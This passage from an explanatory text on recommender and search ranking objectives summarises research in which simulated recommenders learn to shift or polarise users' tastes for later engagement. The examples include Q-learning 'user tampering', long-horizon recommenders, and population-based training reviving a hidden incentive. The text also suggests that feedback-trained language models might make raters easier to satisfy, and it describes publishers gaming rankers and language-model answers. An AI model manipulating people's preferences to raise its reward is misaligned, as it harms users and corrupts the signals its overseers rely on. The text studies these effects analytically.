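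Suppose the factor is always 1.1 (an invented value). Showing the strong-left user a right-wing article instead of a left-wing one loses 0.3 expected clicks now. But it adds 0.04 to the chance of a click on every later left-wing article, so eight of those make up the loss. A one-step recommender would never show the right-wing article. Over 30 recommendations, showing only left-wing articles would get 12 clicks on average, while showing seven right-wing articles and then 23 left-wing ones would get about 18.

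Kasirzadeh and Evans trained a recommender by Q-learning, which estimates the total future reward of each action in each situation. With left-wing users, it used roughly the first quarter of the 30 recommendations to identify their preferences. It then showed mainly right-wing articles for another quarter and left-wing articles for the rest. The pattern for right-wing users was the same with left and right swapped, and the centrist user mostly got centrist articles. The same phases appeared with users who were not included in training.

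Kasirzadeh and Evans call this user tampering. They say a recommender exploits user tampering if, in some situation, its recommendation differs from the one it would have made after the same training in a world where recommendations didn't affect preferences.

They also tried a simple rule, which recommends at random for the first ten articles and then keeps to the source with the best record. It earned a similar reward, but about three of the ten random articles come from the opposing side and polarise the user slightly, which complicates the comparison. They find the result alarming because training repeatedly produced the polarising strategy although a safer one was nearly as good. It could equally be reassuring, since a company that banned the polarising strategy would lose little.

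The polarising effect has some basis in research on social media, but Kasirzadeh and Evans built it into the simulation and chose its strength. The simulated users also can't leave. A real left-wing reader might well close the app after a few right-wing articles in a row, which would make the strategy much less effective. Kasirzadeh and Evans used plain Q-learning because it provably approaches the best strategy, so their result is better evidence of which strategy works best in this small simulation than of what a large commercial recommender would learn.

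### The two horizons compared

In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) trained a one-step and a long-horizon recommender on the same simulated users. Each user's taste is a direction on a circle and starts near 130°. Users gradually adopt tastes they expect the recommendations to satisfy. Users whose tastes are near 80° or 270° choose less randomly, so a recommender can get more engagement from them.

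The table gives the total value of users' choices, judged first by the tastes they ended up with, then by their initial tastes, and finally by the tastes they would have developed with random recommendations.

| Recommender | Value by developed tastes (engagement) | Value by starting tastes | Value by tastes under random recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-step | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-horizon | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
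| Long-horizon, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The long-horizon recommender got 31% more engagement than the one-step recommender, but users would have found its choices worthless by their starting tastes. The one-step recommender shifted users' tastes in the same direction, though less strongly, so a short horizon doesn't prevent the shift. The recommender in the last row learned to score well on all three measures together, so its high values in the last two columns are expected. Its engagement is 30% below that of the unpenalised version, a reduction that Carroll and colleagues describe as slight.

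Carroll and colleagues then asked whether a company could predict such shifts before launch. They trained a model of the users on 7,500 recorded histories, then trained recommenders on that model. Using the model, they estimated the unpenalised long-horizon recommender's total over the three measures at 7.17, when it was really 3.36, and the penalised one's at 15.15, when it was really 15.52. The estimates ranked the two correctly, despite overestimating the worse one. The method relies on an assumed rule for how people choose according to their tastes, which would be hard to get right for real people. They also chose a setting in which a long-horizon recommender would act on its incentive, and they say that not every real setting will be like this.

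A penalty for harm may do nothing if the recommender treats tastes as fixed. *Harm Mitigation in Recommender Systems under User Preference Dynamics* (Chee, Kalyanaraman and colleagues, 2024) considers a platform that never recommends harmful content, though users who reject its recommendations may find some elsewhere. Write c for the chance of a click, h for the chance that someone who looks elsewhere picks something harmful, and λ for the weight of the penalty. The objective is

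c − λ(1 − c)h = (1 + λh)c − λh

If h is fixed, the objective is highest when c is highest, whatever λ is, so the platform shows exactly what it would have shown without the penalty. But if recommendations change tastes, they also change h. Suppose λ is 2, and one policy gets c = 0.5 but moves tastes so that h becomes 0.3, while another gets c = 0.45 and keeps h at 0.1. The first scores 0.20 and the second 0.34, but a platform that ignored the change in tastes would choose the first. Chee and colleagues tested policies that account for such changes on simulated users based on real film ratings. These policies did up to 77% better than the alternatives.

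### How selection brings the incentive back

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) shows why training only on the next click may not be enough to keep a system from learning to influence its users. Auto-induced distributional shift occurs when an algorithm changes the distribution of its own inputs, for example by changing what its users like or which people use it. The incentive to cause this shift is hidden if the learner behaves as if it weren't there, but a change in the training procedure can reveal it.

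Their simplest test with rewards is a game in which a learner repeatedly cooperates or defects. Defecting earns 0.5 more in the current round, while cooperating earns 1 more in the next. A learner that always defects therefore earns −0.5 per round, and one that always cooperates earns 0. Cooperation stands for any action that gives up a little reward now and makes later rounds easier, such as changing a user's taste. A learner that counts only the immediate reward should defect, and ordinary one-step learners almost always did.

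Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which trains many learners in parallel and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Large populations often ended up cooperating, even though each learner's own updates still counted only the immediate reward. Learners that had cooperated in the previous round were better off when the procedure compared learners, so it copied them.

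One-step training sometimes failed even without this selection. In three of five runs of one-step Q-learning, the learner kept cooperating 80 to 90% of the time. It usually repeated its last choice, so its data came mostly from constant cooperation or constant defection, which made cooperation look better.

Krueger and colleagues simulated a news recommender with several types of user. Showing a topic at the top always increased a user's interest in it. Users became more loyal if they liked the top article and drifted away if they didn't. They trained the recommender, a small neural network, to predict the next click, with or without population-based training in groups of 20. With population-based training, predictions became accurate sooner, interests changed faster and further, and the mix of users changed faster. A single type of user typically took over after a few hundred steps.

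More accurate recommenders might change users more whatever the training method, so Krueger and colleagues also compared the two methods at equal accuracy. Users shifted more with population-based training when accuracy was above 60%, but less when accuracy was low. Krueger and colleagues built the shifts into the simulation, so it can show that selection amplifies them but not how large they are among real readers.

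Ordinary product development includes a similar selection step. Staff train several versions on single clicks, run each for a month in an A/B test and keep the winner. A version can win because it changed its users during that month, and the next round of training then starts from the changed users' clicks. Staff compare only a handful of versions, a month apart, so this selection should be weaker than in the game, where larger populations and shorter intervals made the failure more common. Its effects could still accumulate over years of releases.

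This effect can change the loop rate even if nobody's taste changes, because the rate also falls when people whose searches fail stop using the system. A model that learns from single searches isn't rewarded for driving them away, but a version that did so would score better in a month-long comparison of loop rates. A longer test makes it easier to notice that people are leaving, but also gives their departures more time to lower the loop rate.

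Krueger and colleagues tried to remove the incentive by rotating learners among separate copies of the environment, so that each learner faced the effects of another's choices. This largely worked in the simple tests but not in the news simulation.

### Tastes change anyway

All these simulations assume that recommendations change people, and there is some evidence that they do. Krueger and colleagues cite research by Pennycook and colleagues in which exposure to a fake news story made it seem more accurate. This evidence doesn't show that a deployed system has learned to exploit such effects, and in 2022 Carroll and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet measured how much manipulative influence occurs in practice.

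The argument also applies to language models that learn from their users' ratings. Krueger and colleagues point out that any system trained on human feedback might improve its score by making people easier to satisfy. The company's search agent could in principle do this by getting employees used to short, confident answers, so that they rate careful ones lower.

Someone could object that people's tastes change anyway, and that good recommendations ought to change them. A person who discovers jazz through a recommender has not been harmed. Krueger and colleagues accept this, and want to remove the incentive to change preferences without creating an incentive to preserve them, because people should still be able to change their minds in response to good arguments. Kasirzadeh and Evans add that a system with a frozen model of its users would badly serve someone who had developed an interest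 in politics on their own.

The reply is that a shift in taste has to be compared with what would have happened otherwise. Carroll and colleagues measure the shift by how much more people like what they chose than they would have with their baseline tastes. In an invented example, tastes and items are arrows of length 1, and an item's value to a person is the cosine of the angle between the item and their taste. A recommender has moved someone's taste to 80° and shows them an item at 80°, which is worth 1 to them. If the baseline is their starting taste of 130°, the item would have been worth 0.64, so the shift counts as 0.36. If the baseline is the taste they would have drifted to without the recommender, at 170°, the item would have been worth 0, so the shift counts as 1.

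The user's starting taste is a crude baseline, because comparing against it makes every discovery suspect. Carroll and colleagues prefer to compare against random recommendations, which approximate having no recommender. But random recommendations influence people too, and they reflect whatever the catalogue contains. Carroll and colleagues claim only that a system deserves a closer look if it departs far from these "natural" shifts in taste, not that the shifts are good.

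Kasirzadeh and Evans use a different baseline to define tampering. They compare what the recommender shows rather than what happens to the user. Their definition is useful for judging whether training has rewarded a system for changing people, but it would miss a recommender that narrows people's tastes just by showing them what they already like.

Another option is to ask people what they prefer, and Lerman calls for surveys that capture considered preferences as well as quick reactions. The timing of these surveys matters because people whose tastes have changed will often approve of their new tastes.

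As a baseline, the company could leave a randomly chosen group of employees on the old version of the search engine for a year. Random results would be useless for this purpose, because everyone would stop using the search engine. Employees on both versions would change their habits, for instance by learning which wordings work, and the difference between the two groups would be due to the new version. Staff would still have to decide whether that difference was an improvement, since employees would repeat fewer queries if they had learned to ask better questions, but also if they had learned to expect less.

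## Anticipating how publishers adapt to the ranking

Unlike searchers, who mostly change their habits without thinking about the ranker, publishers often change their pages because of it. High rankings bring readers, so anyone who makes money from pages has a reason to learn what the ranker rewards and provide it. This is the adversarial form of Goodhart's law, in which a good signal of quality can stop being one once a search engine starts using it.

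### PageRank, sinks and link farms

Google's founders, Sergey Brin and Larry Page, described PageRank, the best-known signal of this kind, in 1998. It treats a link as a recommendation and gives more weight to links from highly ranked pages. Each page divides its rank equally among the pages it links to, and a computer repeats this step until the ranks barely change.

Suppose the web has only three pages. A links to B, B links to C, and C links back to B. Each page starts with a rank of 1/3. After one step, A has 0, because no page links to it, while B has 2/3 and C has 1/3. B and C then swap these values forever. Their loop receives rank from A but passes none out, which makes it a rank sink.

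The repair is to imagine a reader who follows a random link 85% of the time and otherwise jumps to a random page. A page's rank is the share of time this reader spends there:

rank(p) = 0.15/N + 0.85 × Σ rank(q)/links(q)

Here N is the number of pages, the sum covers every page q that links to p, and links(q) is the number of links on q. In the example, A now gets 0.05, B about 0.486 and C about 0.464. The numbers settle and A keeps some rank, but B and C together still have 95% of the total.

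Link farms exploited this. Suppose a publisher creates k pages that all link to one target page, which links back to each of them. Solving the equations gives the target a rank of

(1 + 0.85k) / (1.85N)

With 1,000 such pages, that is about 460 times the rank of an average page, without any links from anyone else. The rank comes from the random jumps, which were added to fix rank sinks and give every page 0.15/N regardless of its quality. Each page added to the farm therefore brings in a little more rank, which the farm passes on to its target.

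In 2004, Gyöngyi, Garcia-Molina and Pedersen proposed TrustRank, a version of PageRank in which the imagined reader jumps only to pages that people have vetted. A link farm then gets no score unless a chain of links leads to it from a vetted page. Publishers therefore have a reason to buy links from trusted sites, or to buy the sites themselves.

### What a public ranking pays for

Early links were informative partly because nobody earned anything by adding them. Any feature of a page can become less informative once publishers gain from adding it. Whether it stays informative depends on how hard it is for publishers of bad pages to imitate good ones.

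Suppose first place for "best headphones" brings in $500 a month (all figures are invented). One publisher spends $3,000 to buy and test 20 pairs before writing "we tested 20 pairs", and another writes the same sentence without testing any. If the ranker only detects the sentence, both publishers earn the same and the honest one is $3,000 worse off.

Someone looking for a pancake recipe often has to scroll past a long story about the writer's family to reach six ingredients and a few instructions. If careful cooks tend to explain more, length may have been a reasonable sign of quality among pages that weren't written to rank well. But once ranking rewards length, any publisher can add 800 words of childhood memories without improving the recipe. Ranking may not be the only cause, since a longer page also has room for more advertisements.

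Keeping the ranking formula secret slows publishers' efforts to adapt to it, but they can still compare the pages that rank well with those that don't. Search engine optimisation (SEO), the practice of adjusting pages so that they rank higher, is not always harmful, since a descriptive title, for example, helps readers as well as the ranking system.

### A year of product reviews

*Is Google Getting Worse?* (Bevendorff, Wiegmann and colleagues, 2024) provides the best measurements of how publishers' adaptation affects real search results. The researchers searched for the best product in each of 7,392 categories, using queries such as "best headphones". Between August 2022 and September 2023, they repeatedly collected the top 20 results from Bing, DuckDuckGo and Startpage, which shows Google's results. They also ran the queries on ChatNoir, a research search engine that ranks pages by matching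 words and that publishers have little reason to target.

Many review pages carry affiliate links, which earn the publisher a commission when a reader buys something. These links appeared on 29% of the pages from Startpage, 42% from Bing and 41% from DuckDuckGo, compared with 18% from ChatNoir and 2.35% of the whole collection of web pages that ChatNoir searches. The 2.35% is a poor baseline because most web pages have nothing to do with shopping. The 18% is fairer, although ChatNoir's collection is much smaller than Google's.

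Higher-ranked pages had more affiliate links, longer texts and more repetitive wording. Bevendorff and colleagues report a correlation of −0.99 between a page's rank and its number of affiliate links, but they calculated it from the average page at each of the 20 ranks, which removes nearly all the variation between pages. They note that these features can't predict where an individual page will rank.

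Spam sites often vanished from Google's results within two weeks of an update to its ranker, and affiliate pages then slowly became more common again until the next update. Google's results contained somewhat less affiliate spam at the end of the year than at the start. On Bing, the number of affiliate links on the most link-heavy pages fell by almost 70% between February and August 2023. Bevendorff and colleagues think the most likely reading is a continuing contest in which spam repeatedly enters and leaves the results.

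Some publishers used reputations that other people had built. Several spam sites were on domains that spammers had probably bought or hijacked, and others began as apparently genuine review sites and later switched to mass-produced lists. The most common newcomers among the top sites were magazines that also had a product section.

Bevendorff and colleagues also see a decline in text quality across all the search engines, but their evidence is weaker. They measured the share of distinct words in a text, which tends to fall as a text gets longer, and the higher-ranked pages were longer. Affiliate links don't prove that content is bad either, since Wirecutter, which the researchers count as an authentic review site, also earns commissions. The researchers didn't ask searchers whether the results had helped them. And because they observed only what the search engines showed, they can't tell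 how many of these pages publishers would have written anyway.

### CHASE: twenty rounds against a fixed ranker

A simulation can hold the ranker still and change only the pages. Gao, Su and colleagues (2026), in *CHASE*, did this with documents in six domains: retail, video games, books, general web questions, news and debate. Each domain had 20 queries with five to ten documents each. The ranker was a language model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, which never changed. Each of the 20 rounds went as follows:

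1. The ranker orders the documents for each query five times, starting from a different shuffle each time, and the results are averages over the five.
2. A simple statistical model looks for what distinguishes the top 10% from the rest. It uses 25 features, such as word count, number of headings and density of quotations, and keeps the five most telling ones.
3. Another language model rewrites about 29% of the losing documents to bring those five features closer to the winners' average. Its instructions forbid inventing facts.
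4. In every fifth round, a third model scores each document from 1 to 5 for accuracy, completeness and usefulness.

The procedure makes documents resemble the winners in those features. Gao and colleagues tested whether this resemblance remains a sign of quality. They measured the rank correlation, which ranges from −1 to 1, between a document's closeness to the winners' profile and its quality score.

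| Domain | Correlation with quality, start | Correlation with quality, round 20 | Average quality, start | Average quality, round 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retail | 0.110 | 0.063 | 3.51 | 3.62 |
| Video games | 0.129 | 0.062 | 2.27 | 2.23 |
| Books | 0.022 | 0.004 | 3.02 | 2.84 |
| Web | 0.202 | 0.095 | 2.91 | 2.83 |
| News | 0.164 | 0.060 | 2.20 | 2.19 |
| Debate | 0.104 | 0.039 | 3.03 | 3.03 |

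The correlation fell in all six domains, while average quality hardly changed except in books, where it fell, and retail, where it rose. The documents also barely grew more alike, although the simulation's name refers to "homogenization". The main loss was therefore of information, because closeness to the winners' profile became a less reliable sign of quality. Gao and colleagues don't report whether the rewritten documents rose in the ranking. The average rank across all documents can't improve, because one document can rise only if another falls.

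In a control run, the rewriter aimed at randomly chosen features instead of the winners' features. Averaged over the three domains with this control, the correlation fell by 0.007, compared with 0.072 in the main simulation. This supports the claim that the drop depends on optimizing for the ranking, not just on rewriting. The comparison for debate is weak, though, because the correlation in its control run started at only 0.009 and had little room to fall.

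The result also depends on when measurement stops. In news, the correlation was 0.191 after 15 rounds, higher than at the start, and then dropped to 0.060. In retail, it fell to 0.008 within five rounds and later partly recovered. Both correlations were low from the start, so this ranking profile was never a good guide to quality.

Real publishers would probably do more damage than the simulated ones, because the simulated rewriter was instructed to be honest. A separate check of 3,472 rewrites found invented content in only 3.4%. On the other hand, the simulated publishers could learn the ranker's preferences from a clean data set, whereas real ones have to guess from partial and delayed results.

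In an earlier experiment, *Ranking-Incentivized Quality Preserving Content Modification* (2020), students competed against a bot, revising documents over several rounds to rank higher. The students' documents were relevant less often in rounds two to four than in round one. The bot gained more in rank than the active students did without making its documents less relevant. The quality of its text declined each round, but annotators still rated 85% of its documents as high quality in round three. The students' loss of relevance is a more direct harm than the weakened correlation in CHASE, but the contest was short and small.

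### Semantic search and machine-written text

Matching by meaning makes some old tricks useless, such as repeating a keyword 50 times. It also introduces preferences that publishers can exploit. Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Neural Retrievers are Biased Towards LLM-Generated Content*, had a language model rewrite every document in two collections, SciFact (scientific abstracts) and NQ320K (Wikipedia passages). They mixed the rewrites with the originals and searched the mixture. They then scored the ranking twice, once counting only the human-written documents as correct and once only the machine-written ones, and compared the two scores:

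relative difference = (human − machine) / (½ × (human + machine)) × 100%

On SciFact, ANCE, a retriever that uses embeddings, scored 15.3 on the top result for human-written text and 24.7 for machine-written text. Dividing the difference of −9.4 by the average of 20.0 gives a relative difference of −47%, where a negative figure favours machine-written text. BM25, a standard word-matching ranker, scored 26.7 and 21.0, a relative difference of +24%. When a neural model called monoT5 reordered BM25's results, the relative difference was −67%.

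Human judges who didn't know which version was which found the two equally relevant in all but one of 100 sampled pairs, though the judges were the researchers and their colleagues. The bias therefore mostly affects which of two about equally relevant versions ranks higher. For ANCE, it shrinks to −14% when the score covers the top five results, which often include both versions.

Dai and colleagues suggest that retrievers and language models share an architecture and are trained similarly, and that machine-written text has a more concentrated meaning and less noise. They also point to its lower perplexity, as *Perplexity Trap* later did. Huang and colleagues instead blame the relevance labels used in training.

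In *Training-Induced Bias Toward LLM-Generated Content in Dense Retrieval*, Xion and Nejdl repeated the original test and got the same result for four retrievers, but pointed out that all four had been trained on MS MARCO. So they compared other retrievers before and after that training. The table shows the relative difference for the top result.

| Retriever and collection | Before MS MARCO | After MS MARCO |
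|---|---|---|
| Contriever, SciFact | +19.9% | −25.5% |
| Contriever, NQ320K | +17.7% | −22.6% |
| E5, SciFact | −117.2% | −37.7% |
| E5, NQ320K | +51.0% | −17.2% |

After the training, every retriever in the table favours machine-written text. Xion and Nejdl say that the training consistently shifts rankings in that direction, but E5's preference on SciFact weakened from extreme to milder. Two further retrievers strongly favoured machine-written text on NQ320K without any such training (−96% and −91%), so relevance labels are not the only cause. Perplexity explained the preference poorly. When Xion and Nejdl measured it with the retrievers' own encoders, it agreed with relevance about as often as expected by chance.

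Word-matching rankers tend to favour human-written text. *How Do LLM-Generated Texts Impact Term-Based Retrieval Models?* (2025) finds that this preference weakens or even reverses when a language model writes the queries, because these rankers favour documents whose words are distributed like the query's. A company that uses a language model to rewrite queries before a word-matching search could therefore remove human authors' advantage without changing the ranker.

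A user loses nothing on a single search when a model's version of a document ranks above an equally good human-written one. But if a rewrite that costs a few cents moves a page up the results, publishers will use a model to rewrite their pages, and will then have little reason not to let it write the whole page.

*Retrieval Collapses When AI Pollutes the Web* (Yu, Kim and Kim, 2026) reports that when 67% of the documents in a pool were machine-written in an SEO style, those documents made up more than 80% of the search results. Each was about twice as likely to appear as each of the other documents. Answers based on the results stayed about as accurate, so a team that monitored only accuracy would not have noticed the change. In a separate test with deliberately harmful documents, BM25 let through about 19% of the harmful content, and rankers based on language models let through less. These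 rankers can apparently be better at excluding harmful text but worse at keeping human-written text visible, so a team has to test for both.

### When the answer replaces the visit

Many search engines now put an answer written by a language model above the results, with links to a few sources. Publishers have begun to write for these models, a practice called generative engine optimisation. Gao and colleagues cite Aggarwal and colleagues, who found that adding statistics, quotations and citations to a page made it considerably more visible in such answers. They also cite Kumar and Lakkaraju, who changed which products a model recommended by editing the product descriptions.

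Ordinary ranking still matters. In CHASE, a document the model cited in its answer outranked one it didn't cite about 85% of the time. But Gao and colleagues also found that some features that signal evidence were associated with lower ranks in some domains, so the advice to add citations may not work everywhere. If it does work, the obvious risk is that publishers will make up statistics, because that is easier than finding real ones, and people who read only the answer won't see the page the statistics came from.

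An answer also removes much of the reason to visit that page. The Pew Research Center tracked the browsing of about 900 American adults in March 2025. Participants clicked on an ordinary result in 8% of visits to Google pages with an AI summary and in 15% of visits to pages without one. They clicked on a source inside the summary in 1% of visits to pages that had one. Some of the difference in clicks on ordinary results probably comes from the queries, because Google shows summaries more often for questions, and people may be able to answer those from the results page even without a summary.

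The Reuters Institute reported in January 2026 that visits to news publishers from Google search had fallen by about a third in the year to November 2025. The figures came from Chartbeat, an analytics company, and covered more than 2,500 sites. They don't separate the effect of AI answers from the effects of changes in Google's ranker or in people's interest in news.

Google disputes the general picture. Liz Reid, its head of search, wrote in August 2025 that total clicks from search to websites had been "relatively stable" compared with the year before, and that the average click was of higher quality. Google did not publish the data behind these claims. Her claim about total clicks and the other two measurements could all be true. If the share of searches that lead to a click falls by a fifth but people search a quarter more, total clicks stay the same (0.8 × 1.25 = 1). Traffic can also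 shift substantially between sites while the total stays stable, and Reid wrote that some sites were losing traffic while others, such as forums and video sites, were gaining it.

Falling search traffic can make carefully researched pages unprofitable before machine-written ones, even if the ranker treats both kinds alike. Suppose a researched page costs $300 to write and earns $400 from its visitors over its lifetime. If a third of the visits disappear, it earns about $267 and is no longer worth writing. A machine-written page that costs $1 and earns $20 would still earn about $13 after the same loss, so it would remain profitable.

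### Questions to ask before launch

The company in the running example also has publishers, namely its own departments and outside suppliers whose help pages are in the index. Suppose staff want the ranker to promote documents after which people stop searching, since that should lower the loop rate.

Before launching a new ranking signal, the search team should ask who gains from it. A dental insurance supplier gains if its page comes first when employees look for cover. A department that has to show its managers how many people read its pages also gains if those pages rank higher. Both can notice which of their pages do well and write more like them, without being dishonest.

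They should also find out how easily a publisher could fake the signal. Here a publisher might need ten minutes to delete the exceptions, put a confident sentence at the top, and remove the advice to check with human resources. Staff can test part of this in advance by having a language model rewrite 100 documents without changing the facts, putting both versions in the index, and counting how often the rewrite ranks higher. If it does so 70 times, rewriting helps, because a ranker with no preference would place the rewrites higher at least that often in only about one in 25,000 such tests. To test other tactics, they could give two colleagues a day to get some poor documents to the top by any means, then ask judges whether those documents have improved.

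People most easily forget to ask what publishers will write less of. A page that lists exceptions, says that the answer depends on the reader's contract, or refers to a more recent document gives people a good reason to search again. This signal would lower all three kinds of page in the results, and publishers would have less reason to keep them up to date.

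## Testing whether a deployed system has caused harm

Suppose the company launches its ranker after all, and a year later the head of human resources complains that it has made employees careless about the exceptions in company policies. She may be right, but employees may always have skipped the exceptions, or the newest policies may be harder to follow. Four questions help to judge a claim like hers:

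1. Do we know from documents what people tuned the system to do?
2. Did anyone measure the alleged effect?
3. Did anyone show that the objective caused it?
4. Did the people responsible fail to foresee it?

The search team can answer the first question from its written target and the last from its list of foreseen effects. To answer the second, somebody would have to quiz employees about the exceptions, because a few complaints don't show how common the problem is. The third is the hardest because it requires two groups of people whose search engines differ in little but their objective. Microsoft had something close to that with the Bing bug, but outsiders who study a commercial platform rarely do. They make the comparisons they can, and much of the argument about the famous cases is over what those comparisons show.

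### Facebook's points for interactions

In January 2018, Facebook changed how it ranks the News Feed, the list of posts where people spend most of their time on the site. In a blog post quoted by Snopes, the company said it would "prioritize posts that spark conversations and meaningful interactions between people". Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said he expected people to spend less time on Facebook but get more out of it. Hagey and Horwitz (2021), in *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, found a second motive in leaked company documents. Comments, likes and reshares had fallen throughout 2017, and staff feared that people might eventually stop using Facebook.

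The new metric, "meaningful social interactions" or MSI, gave points for what people did with a post. Metz, in *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs*, lists the points for the first half of 2018:

| Interaction | Points |
|---|---|
| Like | 1 |
| Reaction emoji, or reshare without added text | 5 |
| Reply to an event invitation | 15 |
| "Significant" comment, message or reshare | 30 |

"Significant" meant at least about five words or, for shares and messages, a photo or video. Hagey and Horwitz report 30 points for a reply to an event, but the two accounts otherwise agree. Facebook could then multiply the total by 0.5 if the people interacting had only a group in common, or by 0.3 if they were strangers.

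Two invented posts show what this rewards. A friend's holiday photo with 100 likes and two long comments scores 100 + 60 = 160 points if interactions between friends count in full. A political post with five likes, ten angry reactions and 20 long comments, all from strangers arguing with one another, scores (5 + 50 + 600) × 0.3 = 196.5 points. It scores higher than the photo even though interactions between strangers count for only 30% of their full value.

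Staff built the first version in little more than a month. They surveyed over 69,000 people in five countries and found that people cared more about whom they interacted with than about the type of interaction. Many put a low value on having their posts reshared, yet a reshare with a few words added earned as many points as 30 likes. Staff had also looked at experiments on how feedback affects how much people post, so the points partly reflected what would keep people posting.

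Complaints came within months. In autumn 2018, Jonah Peretti, the head of the publisher BuzzFeed, wrote to Facebook that the ranking was rewarding divisive material. A BuzzFeed list about things white people say had drawn 16,000 comments, many from people arguing about race, while its pieces on self-care and animals did poorly. BuzzFeed's traffic had dropped by 13% in the first half of the year, so Peretti had a business reason to want the ranking changed. But Facebook's own research supported his complaint. In an internal memo that November, a researcher reported that BuzzFeed links got more clicks when their comments were more negative, and that the problem extended well beyond BuzzFeed.

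Political parties also complained. One Polish party's social media team told Facebook that the new ranking had caused its posts to go from half negative to 80% negative. This is the team's own estimate, and a party that attacks its opponents has a motive to blame the algorithm. Hagey and Horwitz also cite a 43% rise in insults and threats on Spanish political pages over 15 months, but those months followed the clashes over Catalan independence, which could explain the rise. Nieman Lab's *One year in, Facebook's big algorithm change* (2019) reports that divisive topics had moved up in data from NewsWhip, an outside tracking company. But NewsWhip couldn't observe Facebook without the change, so something else could have caused that shift too.

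Facebook's own tests are the best evidence on cause. One part of its ranking formula for meaningful social interactions (MSI), called "downstream MSI", raised a post if the model predicted that people further along a chain of reshares would comment on it or share it. Early tests showed that weakening this part for civic and health posts reduced the spread of false content, and Facebook made that change in spring 2020. *How Facebook Fills the Feed* reports that giving the angry emoji a lower weight similarly limited the spread of misinformation and other low-quality content. Neither account gives the size of the reductions. The tests concern what people saw, so they don't show that MSI made anyone angrier or more partisan.

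Facebook's replies partly address a different charge. A spokesman, Andy Stone, said that a ranking change was not the source of the world's divisions and that some partisan divisions had been growing for decades. That is surely true, but the narrower claim in the internal memos was that the change had made political and news content on Facebook worse. A spokeswoman told Metz that MSI was not a "sea change", since the ranking had already used likes, comments and shares, and that Facebook had run three tests of it before launch. The change did well by the company's own measures, with comments falling more slowly and more people using Facebook each day.

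Facebook foresaw some of the consequences and had warned publishers that they would probably lose traffic. It seems not to have foreseen at launch that the change would reward outrage, but it could no longer claim ignorance once researchers had described the effect in November 2018. In April 2020, Anna Stepanov, who led a team working on the problem, proposed weakening downstream MSI for other kinds of content. According to her memo, Zuckerberg was open to testing this but said, "We wouldn't launch if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact." From then on, Facebook knew about and accepted at least some of the effect.

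Facebook planned to cut the angry emoji to zero points around October 2020, and in August 2021 it announced wider tests that gave less weight to predicted comments and shares on political posts. *Changes to the Facebook Algorithm Decreased News Visibility Between 2021-2024* (2025) attributes a decline in news visibility to further changes that followed. An experiment on today's Facebook would therefore provide little evidence about the ranking used in 2018.

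### What Twitter's ranker selected

Researchers can study a feed without the company's help if they can see what it shows. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) reports a study of this kind, done on Twitter (now X) in February 2023. Twitter's ranker predicted ten kinds of engagement, such as replying to a tweet or spending two minutes on it.

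In February 2023, 806 American Twitter users installed a browser extension that collected the first ten tweets from their ranked feed. Milli and colleagues also collected the ten newest tweets from the accounts each person followed. They mixed the two sets in random order and asked each person, among other things, what emotions each tweet expressed and whether they wanted to see more like it.

The ranked tweets expressed more anger than the chronological ones, by 0.47 standard deviations, and more hostility towards the reader's political opponents or allies, by 0.24. If the ratings followed bell curves, a random ranked tweet would be angrier than a random chronological one about 63% of the time and more hostile about 57%. The difference in anger was larger among political tweets, at 0.75. Reading the ranked tweets made people feel worse about the other party (by 0.17) and slightly better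 about their own (by 0.08).

People rated the ranked tweets slightly higher than the chronological ones overall, by 0.06 standard deviations. But they rated the ranked political tweets 0.18 standard deviations lower, even though Twitter's own experiments had found that the ranked feed made people spend more time on the site. The lower ratings suggest that the ranker wasn't simply showing people angry tweets they enjoyed.

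A chronological feed is an imperfect comparison for judging an objective, because it also leaves out everything from accounts a person doesn't follow. Milli and colleagues therefore built a third feed from the same tweets. They gave each tweet 1 point if the person wanted more like it, 0 if they were indifferent and −1 if they didn't, and kept the ten highest-scoring tweets. This feed was less angry and less partisan than Twitter's, which is good evidence that the choice of objective matters.

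But it also showed people fewer tweets from their opponents, and nearly all of the reduction in hostility came from removing attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side were about as common as before. When Milli and colleagues broke ties in favour of less hostile tweets, the feed became much less hostile without showing people more of their own side. They had only about 20 tweets per person to choose from, half of which Twitter's ranker had already picked, so a platform choosing from millions of tweets might find civil ones from both sides.

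The users in the audit were younger and more Democratic than Twitter users in general, and they read every tweet for a survey instead of scrolling past most of them. It's also unclear from the audit whether the users' feelings about the other party lasted beyond the next tweet.

### Experiments that change people's feeds

*Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2025) tested whether such posts affect people for longer by changing the feeds of 1,256 X users during the 2024 US presidential campaign. Affective polarisation is dislike of people in the other party, as distinct from disagreement over policy. A language model checked political posts for eight signs of partisan hostility or antidemocratic attitudes, such as support for political violence, and marked posts with at least four. The feeds stayed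 unchanged for three days. For the next seven, a browser extension moved the marked posts down for some users and added more of them for others. Each group had its own control group with an unchanged feed.

The preprint *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024) reports that people who saw fewer of these posts felt 2.1 degrees warmer towards the other party on a scale from 0 to 100, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.2 to 4.1. People who saw more of them felt 2.5 degrees colder, with an interval from 0.2 to 4.8. Both intervals come close to zero, but the evidence is stronger because the two experiments moved people in opposite directions. Anger and sadness also changed while people were reading, but not in the survey afterwards.

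Piccardi and colleagues found no significant effect on engagement, and suggest that a platform could reduce hostility with little downside. But hostile posts may increase sharing. People who were shown more of them shared 1.07% of the posts they saw, compared with 0.52% in the control group, and the experiment was too small to tell whether the difference was due to chance.

One study found that Twitter's ranker selected hostile posts, and the other found that hostile posts make people colder towards the other party. Together they don't establish that the ranker polarises people, because they used different definitions of hostility at different times, and in Piccardi and colleagues' data the marked posts got no more engagement than moderate political ones. To test whether it does, someone would have to switch the real ranker on and off.

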